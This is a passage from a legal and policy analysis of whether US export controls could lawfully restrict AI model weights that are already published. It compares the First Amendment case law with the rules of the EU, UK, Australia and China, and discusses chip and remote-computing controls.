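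A rule that keeps published weights subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would also need an export control classification number (ECCN), because being subject to the EAR does not by itself create a licence requirement, and general-purpose weights are now EAR99, the category for items not on the control list. BIS would have to write a new control-list entry without the note that excluded published weights from ECCN 4E091. It could define the entry by the number of operations used in training, as it did in 2025, or by tested abilities such as breaking into computer networks. People who merely hold a copy cannot check either, so the fairest entry would also list the covered models by name.

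The closing words cover leaked files and files posted before the rule. BIS would also need to define posting on a website as an export, as Commerce did for encryption in 1996, and exempt sites that take adequate precautions to keep foreigners out. Without that definition, officials would have to prove that a particular person abroad had downloaded the file.

Altered copies are another drafting problem. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* counts at least 100,000 models built on Meta's Llama series. Paragraph (d) would affect thousands of small developers if it covered every model derived from a listed one, but if it covered none, anyone could avoid it by fine-tuning the file for a few hours. BIS could cover quantized and lightly tuned copies and exclude models with substantial further training, though some of the excluded models would be more dangerous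 than the original.

Commerce would not have to invite public comments, but the Export Control Reform Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*, 2021) requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain why. If BIS used its separate power over emerging technologies (§ 4817), the process for identifying them would have to include a comment period. Officials would also have to consider how well the controls would limit the technology's spread to foreign countries, which is a difficulty when the weights are already available there.

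### What the export statute allows

The Act's definitions favour BIS because they do not exclude published information. Section 4812 requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". An item is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes information "in tangible or intangible form" needed to develop, produce or use an item.

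That exclusion comes from the older regulations, which § 4826 keeps in force only until officials modify or revoke them. Those regulations already contained the encryption exception when Congress passed the Act in 2018, so Congress adopted a system that still controlled some published software. Cremean (2026) argues in *AI Export Controls* that the Act authorises controls on commercial AI as a dual-use technology, but treats the openness of much AI software as a complication.

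The Act's statement of policy is less helpful to BIS. Officials are to use export controls only "to the extent necessary" and after considering the effect on the economy. According to section 4811(6), unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and officials should use such controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. Commerce must also have a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item makes a control ineffective.

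A developer could cite these provisions against a rule controlling weights that are already on servers in a dozen countries. But the words "generally" and "should" give officials wide discretion, and an identical copy of an American file may not count as a foreign item. The Act also shields BIS from the usual legal claim that a rule is arbitrary. The provisions would therefore probably help the developer more in lobbying Congress than in court.

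### The protection for informational materials

Section 4813(b) is a more serious obstacle because it bars BIS from using the Act to control any item that the President could not control under section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the emergency-powers law that Bernstein also cited. It thus makes IEEPA's protection for informational materials part of the statute that authorizes the EAR, and § 4817 repeats that limit for emerging technologies. The Harvard Law Review essay is therefore mistaken in saying that the EAR lack this limit.

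IEEPA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, protects exports of "any information or informational materials" regardless of format. The examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and the list is open-ended, but its examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to. In 2020 two federal trial judges blocked Commerce's restrictions on TikTok partly under this clause, but they were thinking of the videos and photographs that people shared on the app.

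The protection has an exception for exports "otherwise controlled" under two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, one on national security controls and one on certain foreign policy controls. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, in the law that created the current export statute, but never updated the exception's reference to them. A court could now read the exception in several ways.

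If the exception ended when the sections were repealed, informational materials are now fully protected. On a broad reading, BIS could no longer control even unpublished drawings of a jet engine, because those are information too. A judge is unlikely to accept that Congress abolished most technology controls by failing to update a citation.

If the reference now means the 2018 Act, the protection is nearly circular, because it would shield informational materials from BIS control only when BIS did not control them. It would still bar only some foreign policy controls.

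A court could also give the reference its old meaning. Judges often assume that a statute citing a particular section of another law adopts that section as it stood when the statute was enacted, and that a later repeal does not affect the reference. Paragraph (d) would then survive as a national security control, if the exception extends to items officials add to the list later. Judge Patel read it that way in 1997. BIS would be wise to state a national security purpose in the rule.

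The developer has a good answer to all three readings. A judge could avoid absurd results by limiting "informational materials" to things already available to the public, like most of the examples in the list. BIS would keep its power over private engine drawings, and § 4813(b) would still have an effect. But paragraph (d) would be unlawful, because it would apply only to public files. The government would reply that this reading also threatens the existing exceptions for encryption and guns, which BIS has kept for years without objection from Congress. The government's position seems slightly better, mainly because a weights file does not closely resemble a film or a newspaper, but a judge could reasonably rule either way.

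Congress has known about the broken reference since at least 2024, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* listed a correction among the bill's purposes. The bill did not become law.

### Would a court want clearer words?

The Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so anyone suing over paragraph (d) would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A general complaint that Congress never mentioned open weights would therefore probably fail. A challenger would instead rely on section 4813(b), which is a specific prohibition.

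A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the doctrine will require new legislation before agencies can run an approval system for frontier AI that controls training, the release of weights and access through APIs. Paragraph (d) would do much less, and it would use a power over technology exports that Congress has granted.

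The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, supports arguments on both sides. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Court contrasted IEEPA with another trade law that expressly authorises duties. Commerce is in a stronger position than the President was in that case, because its statute mentions exports, software and technology. But the statute has no comparable language about regaining control of information that is already public.

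Judges also tend to read an unclear statute narrowly if a broad reading would raise constitutional doubts. This practice could matter more here than the major questions doctrine, especially if the rule covered a popular model with thousands of American users. Opponents would add that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in 2024 that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over transfers of AI systems. The committee's statement is modest evidence, since its majority was promoting a bill, and BIS claimed the authority eight months later when it created 4E091.

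Recent bills would do little to settle the matter. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 proposal comes closest. According to Just Security, it would ban exports of all AI models to China, including open-source ones. An ordinary download page also serves users in China, so the ban would in effect forbid posting models on one. Congress has not passed the bill.

Other bills deal with neighbouring problems:

- H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, applies only to items that are already controlled, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).
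- The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, concerns exports of advanced chips.
- The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, another bill in Congress, is aimed at foreigners who extract the workings of closed American models.
- A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That is most naturally a power over models that nobody has released yet.

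By contrast, The Star (2026), a Malaysian newspaper, describes a bill that would encourage people to adopt American open-source models and warn them about Chinese ones. A judge looking for signs that Congress wants BIS to restrict open weights would find Congress divided.

### When the information is already out

The First Amendment cases on information that has already spread are inconsistent. Their results depend largely on what the government or a private plaintiff was trying to protect.

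By the time the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, several newspapers had printed parts of the secret history. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, wrote that much of the threatened damage had already happened, and he doubted that an order against the newspapers would prevent the rest. But he suggested that the government might still bring criminal charges after publication.

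The government did better at first in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article anyway, finding that some of its central ideas were not public and that it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He kept the order in place even after it emerged that secret reports on the subject had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. But that September a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

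So partial disclosure did not defeat the order, but fuller disclosure left the government with no reason to defend it. Warren could say that the article brought scattered facts together in a new way, whereas the government could not make that argument about a mirror of a weights file, which adds nothing to the original.

In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court threw out a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, which the sheriff's department had mistakenly included in a report in its press room. It held that when someone lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the government may punish its publication only to serve an interest of the highest order. The Court also thought that punishing people for repeating what is already available does little to protect privacy.

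*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is more useful for leaks. An unknown person had illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials, and a radio host who had no part in the recording later played it on air. The Court protected the broadcast, reasoning that the usual way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. Someone who mirrors leaked weights on a website could argue that they are in the radio host's position. But the call concerned a public labour dispute, and the Court expressly left open whether the same rule protects someone who discloses trade secrets. A company's unreleased weights are usually trade secrets.

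The government's best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit upheld an order barring the publisher of a hacker magazine from posting the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The program was already on many websites when film studios sued. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, rejected the argument that this made an order against one publisher pointless. He reasoned that a person who threatens to burn a neighbour's pasture is not excused because a wildfire is already coming. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did.

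A California case about the same program had the opposite result. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a state appeals court overturned an order against posting DeCSS because the plaintiff relied on trade secret law, and the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left. The studios in the New York case were trying to reduce copying, and every additional person with the program could copy more films, so their case did not depend on secrecy.

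### Applying these cases to weights

Much therefore depends on which harm BIS says it wants to prevent. If the purpose is to keep a model from the Chinese military, and the Chinese military has already downloaded it, the case resembles *Bunner*, because taking down an American download page would not remove the military's copy. If the purpose is to limit how many people abroad can easily run a model that writes malware, the case is closer to *Corley*, because further downloads add to the danger.

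The answer also depends on whether posting weights is speech. If it is not, the fact that the file has already spread matters mainly to whether a control is good policy, because a rule that removes a file from its most popular source would easily pass the rational-basis test.

If posting weights is speech but the rule targets their function, *Corley* is the closest precedent, though it is not binding outside the Second Circuit. In that case, Congress had banned trafficking in programs like the one at issue, and the court issued its final order after a trial. Paragraph (d) would instead require permission in advance, so the developer would also object to the licensing procedure. The Act does little to answer that objection, since it expresses only a "sense of Congress" that officials should generally decide applications within 30 days.

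Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system for new models even if the First Amendment applies, by treating it as an administrative prior restraint with procedural safeguards. Their reasoning works less well for weights that are already public, because the government would have to show that its rule reduces a real harm, and the evidence for that gets weaker as copies multiply. If a court instead treated the rule as a classic prior restraint, officials would have to prove that this particular posting would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which they almost certainly could not do for a model already available on twenty foreign sites.

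*Florida Star* and *Bartnicki* help less than their general language suggests. They protect people who report truthful information about public affairs, and a weights file does not report anything. They would greatly help a journalist who described how a leaked model worked, but paragraph (d) would not stop the journalist from doing that.

### Foreign weights and domestic copies

The EAR can apply to American weights anywhere in the world, but they apply much less broadly to foreign weights. If a company in Hangzhou trained a model without controlled American technology and posted it on a server in China, paragraph (d) would not affect that posting. Paragraph (d) could apply to a copy on a server in Virginia, because everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The Virginia site would then need a licence to send the model to Brazil, although Brazilians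 could still download it from China without one.

BIS could avoid this by limiting the paragraph to weights of US origin. American developers would then complain, with some justification, that the government had restricted their models and left equally capable Chinese ones alone. A court applying strict scrutiny would take that complaint seriously.

The usual 25 per cent test for controlled US content is hard to apply to models that combine American and foreign work, because it measures that content by value. If a French laboratory fine-tunes free American weights and sells the result, the American share is zero if measured by the price of the download, but nearly all of the model's value if measured by the cost of training. BIS could fix this by removing the value test for these models, as it has for a few other items.

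The Act itself defines "export", which limits what BIS can control within the United States, and BIS can't change that limit by amending the EAR. An American who gives the weights to another American in Ohio has not exported them. BIS can regulate some activities of US persons that don't involve exports, but only for a short list of dangers such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services.

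The Act's deemed-export rule would also cause trouble for ordinary people. If weights are technology, a graduate student in Ohio who copies a listed model onto an Indian classmate's laptop has made a deemed export to India, even though doing the same thing a week earlier may have been legal. BIS could exempt deemed exports of files that were public before the new control took effect. It would have little security reason not to, since the classmate could have downloaded the file at home.

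### Files posted or downloaded before the rule

The Constitution forbids the government to punish someone for an act that was legal when they did it. So a developer who posted weights in March could not face charges for that upload under a rule that took effect in October.

The rule could still apply to the developer's later conduct, including leaving the page up, because each download from abroad after October is a new transmission. BIS could reduce the unfairness by giving websites a few weeks to remove the file or screen visitors.

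People would also need to know about the rule. A criminal conviction under the Act requires a wilful violation and carries up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness, and the 2021 text sets them at up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, after a chance for a hearing. A free download has no transaction value, so the $300,000 maximum would apply. If every foreign download counted separately, a site that overlooked the rule while 10,000 people abroad downloaded the file could in theory face $3 billion in penalties. An agency would be unlikely to seek that much, but the threat would persuade most sites to delete the file.

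### Five people with the same file

Suppose an American company posted a model's weights in March under the MIT licence. In October, paragraph (d) takes effect, and BIS requires an export licence to send the model to any country except Canada.

The company is the simplest target. It must take the page down, screen out foreign visitors or get a licence. It has the best speech claim of the five, since it made the file and chose to publish it. It would have the most trouble arguing that the rule is unfair, because it employs people to track new rules in the Federal Register. If it keeps a screened page for Americans, a court may think the burden on speech is small.

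A US mirror site that copied the weights in April has the same duty, since a download from its server to Germany is an export regardless of who made the model. The MIT licence is no defence, even though the site obtained the file lawfully and the company had invited everyone to share it, because the company could not give away the government's rights. If the site hosts whatever its users upload, it might invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content. That could help against civil penalties, but it does not block federal criminal charges.

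If a user in Chicago emails a small version of the model to a friend in Munich, that is clearly an export because the file has left the country, even if the friend is an American on holiday. The user can cite another part of IEEPA, which protects personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value". That argument is uncertain, since a free file can still be valuable and § 4813(b) refers to protected items, not protected communications. Prosecuting the user would be a poor use of an investigator's time if the friend could have downloaded the same file from a server in Singapore.

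The foreign host in Singapore has a copy from April. The Act covers reexports by foreign persons, so the host formally needs a US licence to send the file to Indonesia. The Act also covers some transfers within one country, if the end user or end use changes. The host has no First Amendment rights in Singapore, but it can fairly object that the file was outside the EAR when it arrived. By contrast, goods that BIS newly controls were usually already subject to the EAR, so their owners could expect the rules to change. A US court might still enforce the rule against a host with American staff or bank accounts. A host without them can ignore the rule unless its own government helps enforce it.

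The last person, in Denver, downloaded the weights in May and has kept them on a hard drive ever since. Keeping a file is not an export, and neither is running it at home. Paragraph (d) would not restrict her unless she sent the weights abroad or shared them with a foreign person. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), when it let the government ban sales of eagle-feather artefacts that owners had acquired legally before the ban, though they could still keep them.

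Section 4819 could threaten even her, because it forbids anyone to store or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation "has occurred" in connection with it. That rule makes sense for a smuggled machine, but with a digital file, an aggressive prosecutor could argue that every copy is the same item, so one illegal posting in November would bring all copies under the ban. A court should reject that argument and look at her particular copy, which she obtained legally. Someone who knowingly downloads the file from an illegal mirror after October would be in a weaker position.

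### What the rule could forbid and what it could achieve

Paragraph (d) could prohibit many transfers that BIS could not prevent. BIS could lawfully threaten the company, the mirror and the user in Chicago, and perhaps the host in Singapore, but people in Jakarta could still download the file. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" because people would get around them through theft or intermediaries. Checking every customer's identity would also make open models much less open. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints".

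These are good reasons not to adopt the rule, but they do not make it unlawful. Governments ban plenty of things that people can still get. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show only that the rule serves its interest better than having no rule. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in 2025, it repeated that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop".

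A partly effective rule may also be useful in practice. Just Security notes that states such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may depend more on open ones. Some of those groups would give up if the official page disappeared and the remaining copies were slow to download, incomplete or infected with malware. Very large models are expensive to host, so a few removals could make them much harder to find. The government would need evidence of this for the particular model, such as download figures before and after a removal.

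The reply has limits, because a court that takes free speech seriously will not accept a rule that achieves almost nothing. BIS would have a respectable case for controlling a huge model released yesterday and copied to two foreign sites. But with a small model that millions of people have had for a year, BIS would be asking Americans to stop sharing a file that everyone else could still share. A judge who thought weights were speech would probably strike down that application of the rule, even if the rule itself survived.

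## What do other countries' laws say about published weights?

Most countries that control technology exports exempt information that is already public, so their control lists usually don't cover weights that anyone can download and pass on. Countries differ more in how they regulate the first upload. British officials require a licence for some transfers made before publication, Australia makes it a crime to publish military technology without approval, and in October 2026 China proposed requiring licences for new open releases of its most capable models.

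### The Wassenaar notes

Many of these exemptions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on lists of military and dual-use items to control. The United States, the UK, Australia and nearly all EU members take part, but China does not. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each government puts the lists into its own law and may control more than the lists require.

General notes to the lists exempt technology and software that are "in the public domain". An older copy of the text, hosted by the Warsaw computing centre ICM, defines this as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and adds that copyright does not count as a restriction. This definition is much closer to the EAR's "published" than to the ITAR's "public domain", despite the shared name, because it has no closed list of publication channels.

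A model on an open download page under the MIT licence easily meets the definition, whether its weights are technology or software. The distinction could matter if a licence forbids redistribution. The Wassenaar software note also exempts software that shops sell to anyone from stock and that buyers can install without much help from the supplier. A developer who sold copies of a model to anyone could try to use this exemption even if buyers were not allowed to share the file, but only if weights are software. The drafters had boxed programs in mind, and a court might not accept that a free download is a retail sale.

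The Wassenaar Arrangement's public-domain exemption covers encryption software, though its retail exemption does not. The special US rules for published encryption therefore go further than the arrangement requires, and another member could likewise adopt a national rule for published weights without violating the arrangement.

As of 2025, the Wassenaar lists had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed the rules in the EU, the US, China and the UK and found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. For now the exemption matters mainly for specialised models. For example, an engine maker might fine-tune a model on unpublished data about casting turbine blades, and the new weights could then count as controlled technology.

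### The European Union

The EU includes the notes in Annex I of its dual-use regulation (2021/821), the control list that all member states share. Their wording predates the regulation, since an earlier EU annex posted on IPEX (a website run by European parliaments) already exempted information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Global Affairs Canada uses the same three exemptions.

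The regulation's definition of "export" includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. If the engine maker is French and posts its turbine model on a public website, it seems to export the weights as soon as people outside the EU can download them. The exemption covers only what is already available, and the regulation has no equivalent of BIS's answer that a first publication needs no licence.

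In the closest European case, the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier in 2012 that he needed an export licence to publish a paper on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest, got the licence and sued. A trial court sided with the government in 2013, rejecting his arguments that the work was basic research and used methods that were already public. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper. So there is some European authority for licensing a first publication, but it is weak and does not concern model weights.

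The regulation also lets officials control items that are not on the list. Under Article 4, they can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The public-domain notes limit what the list covers, so it is unclear whether they would protect a developer from either power.

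### The United Kingdom

After Brexit, Great Britain kept the EU's previous dual-use regulation, and the *UK export control list 2025* (2025) still incorporates that regulation's list. The government's guidance for universities, *Export controls applying to academic research*, exempts technology and software in the public domain and says the government does not aim to vet scientific papers.

However, planning to publish something does not put it in the public domain. In August 2024 the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles British licences, updated the guidance to make this explicit. The trade journal WorldECR (2024) reported that anyone who sends controlled research abroad for peer review or publication needs a licence, and that "once published the requirement of the licence will lapse". The EAR are less strict, because they exempt transfers to editors and reviewers.

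The guidance is less clear about the upload. HEECA (2022), the association of export control staff at British universities, advised that posting a paper on a public preprint server is not controlled, but sending it to a collaborator or funder beforehand is. The University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls* makes a similar distinction. But many preprint servers and model-hosting sites are abroad, so a file uploaded to one leaves the country shortly before the public can see it. Read literally, the 2024 wording about sending research overseas for publication covers that upload. A British laboratory with controlled weights would be safer posting them on a server in Britain first, or asking for a licence.

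Imperial College London takes a stricter view, telling its researchers that material is not in the public domain if people must register for it, if a supplier controls its sale, or if only certain people may have it. By that standard, weights would lose the exemption if their download page asked for a name and an email address, even if nobody was ever turned away. The Wassenaar definition doesn't obviously support this, since it concerns restrictions on passing the material on, and a registration form only affects who gets it first. Imperial's advice isn't law, but a cautious developer in Britain would not require registration.

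Imperial also excludes material published in breach of a statutory prohibition, such as classified documents. This exclusion would probably not apply to Meta's leaked LLaMA weights, because the leaker broke licence terms and no export rule covered the file. It could apply to weights on a control list, since uploading them without an export licence could itself be the breach. Imperial adds that publishing controlled technology to get around export controls may be a crime.

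Under section 8 of the UK's Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not make an export control order that regulates making information generally available to the public, or communicating information that is already publicly available, unless the interference is necessary and no greater than necessary. The minister decides what is necessary based on the circumstances when the order is made, so a court would probably give that decision considerable deference. Even so, a minister who wanted to stop people sharing a two-year-old model would have to explain why that was still necessary. The US export statute does not expressly require BIS to do the same.

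### Australia's publication offence

Australia controls publication directly, so prosecutors need not argue that posting a file is an export. Section 14A of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 makes it an offence to publish technology from the military part of the country's control list to the public, or a section of it, without the defence minister's approval. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The offence applies to anyone who publishes from Australia and to Australians who publish from elsewhere, even if no foreigner opens the file.

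Section 14A makes an exception for technology that someone has already lawfully made public. An Australian contractor needs approval to post weights trained on unpublished missile data, but a student who reposts the file after an approved release does not. Because the earlier release must have been lawful, the exception does not cover a student who copies the weights to another site after an employee leaks them, however many people already have them.

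In Australia, developers do not need approval to publish dual-use technology, but the minister can forbid a particular publication by notice if it would harm the country's security, defence or international relations. That power covers only technology on the control list, which does not include a general-purpose chatbot's weights. Neither the publication offence nor the notice power would therefore ordinarily stop an Australian company from releasing them.

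### China's draft on open releases

One of China's two systems for controlling technology exports, the Export Control Law of 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Although China is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a notice on dual-use items summarised by ReConnect China, a European research project, singles out the familiar three categories of public-domain technology, basic research and ordinary patent applications.

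The other system is a catalogue that the commerce ministry keeps under the Foreign Trade Law. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, need a licence for those it restricts, and may export the rest after registering the contract.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not cover the many Chinese models that people around the world have already downloaded.

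China's technology export controls cover new releases. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, covers an interview in which the commerce ministry's spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would get automatic licences, so a company could in practice go ahead as soon as it reported the release. The ministry thus treats the first upload as an export, but one it expects to approve.

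According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft restricts a large model if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train (the figure BIS chose for its own entry in 2025), has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Training on data that the state classes as "important" also makes a model restricted, and training on "core" data makes its export prohibited. In 荣's examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the parameter limit, at 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. The new rules would barely affect it because DeepSeek has already posted the full weights under the MIT licence. ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter limit and is closed, so the public-domain exclusion would not cover it.

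A successor to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be a new file, and its developer would have to report it. The burden looks light, and Beijing has reasons to keep it light. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes China's support for open weights as a hedge against US restrictions on computing exports. But officials would know about each major release beforehand, and they could stop one by withdrawing the automatic licence, without having to show that publication is an export. The automatic licence probably would not help a developer whose model was trained on core data, since companies may not export prohibited technology at all.

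One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must state the recipient, the destination and the expected price, which suits a contract between two companies much better than a free download with no known recipients. Even so, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

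The draft distinguishes between copies of a model and use of it more clearly than the US order to Anthropic did. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not API access. A Chinese company could therefore answer prompts from Brazil without a licence, but would need one to install an unpublished restricted model on a Brazilian customer's servers.

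### Limits without a First Amendment

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member, protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this broadly. In a 2013 case brought by two founders of The Pirate Bay, it accepted that Article 10 covered running a file-sharing site, but rejected their complaint because Sweden had good reason to convict them of helping people infringe copyright. A developer in Europe would therefore have a decent chance of establishing that Article 10 covers a weights file, without having to show that a human can read it.

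Most of the argument would then be about whether the restriction is justified. It must have a basis in law, pursue an aim that Article 10 allows, such as national security, and be necessary in a democratic society, and therefore proportionate. The Convention does not ban prior restraints, but the court examines them very carefully. The court also gives governments considerable leeway on security.

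That leeway shrinks once information is public. In the 1980s British courts barred two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European court held in 1991 that the order was justified at first, but not after the book had gone on sale in the United States and copies had reached Britain. In a Dutch case, the magazine *Bluf!* had obtained a secret-service report. The police seized the print run, but the editors reprinted the issue and sold about 2,500 copies on the streets of Amsterdam. A Dutch court then ordered the issue withdrawn from circulation. The European court ruled against the Netherlands in 1995, finding that the information was no longer secret by the time of the withdrawal.

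These rulings would help a website that mirrors weights already posted abroad. But like the California ruling on DVD software, they concerned secrecy, so they would help the site less against a government that wanted to limit how many people could run a dangerous model.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression and scientific research, and EU measures must be suitable for their purpose and go no further than necessary. A court could question whether a French ban on sharing a file would achieve anything when the same file was on servers in Singapore. In Britain, judges can usually quash a ministerial order that breaches Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

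Australia has no national bill of rights, but its High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. That freedom would help someone publishing an argument about missile policy far more than someone publishing the weights of a missile-related model. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation for violating it. No European or Australian court appears to have decided whether any of these protections applies to model weights.

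These governments' controls also have limited geographic reach. EU controls mostly apply when something leaves the EU, or when someone in the EU makes it available outside. If a French laboratory lawfully sends a file to a company in Brazil, that company generally needs no EU licence to pass it to Indonesia, unless the original licence imposed a condition. The EAR, by contrast, would still apply to an unpublished American file after it reached Brazil.

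China tried to go further with a 2025 notice on rare earths, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required foreign exporters to get Chinese approval for certain goods made abroad with even trace amounts of Chinese material, but Beijing suspended it a month later. A similar rule for AI could cover a model that a company in Berlin had fine-tuned from Chinese weights. The October 2026 draft is narrower, since the ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

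## Which controls can still apply after weights are released?

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still work at the right points after publication. According to Just Security, Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer and advised on sanctions and export controls there. The argument fits the structure of the law, because the exclusion for published information exempts only the file. Someone who has the file still needs chips to run it, and may also need a cloud company, engineers and a way to pay them. US law can regulate all of these even when the weights are public, though each control has gaps.

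### Chips and rented computing

The government's legal authority is strongest over chips, because § 734.7 excludes technology and software but not physical goods. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. But the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's earlier opinions on remote access left rented computing capacity outside the EAR. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory that could not have bought them itself.

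The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs a licence then. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case. It gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has a US headquarters and the exporter files reports.

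According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips, running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the 2025 rule on weights. A company that wants to train a leading model will therefore easily exceed the 12 million limit.

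A company that only wants to run a model may not need enough chips to reach the threshold. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit in the memory of 35 H100s, so a customer could rent enough chips to run a dozen copies and stay under the threshold.

A laboratory might also get around the rule by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, since the threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. The rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. Chinese companies also increasingly have chips of their own. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could run K3 within a day of its release.

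Early reports suggest that the rule could delay future models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.ai had planned to release a model of about three trillion parameters in November, but may now have to wait until 2027. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, made a week after the rule took effect. Z.ai's model was also late because US companies have become better at preventing distillation.

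Critics doubt that chip controls achieve much in the long run. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers can improve models with more efficient algorithms and designs, which need less computing power. A July 2026 article in Lawfare calls the controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while they were in force. It adds that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

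Those figures show that the controls did not stop Chinese developers, but not how far the developers would have got without the controls. A model's share of traffic also depends on its price as well as its quality. In August 2026, Just Security took the more moderate view that export controls may "buy time" but cannot decide who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open-weight releases.

### New files and model outputs

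If a company in California fine-tunes K3 and keeps the result private, the new file is subject to the EAR like any other private derivative, even though the original model is Chinese.

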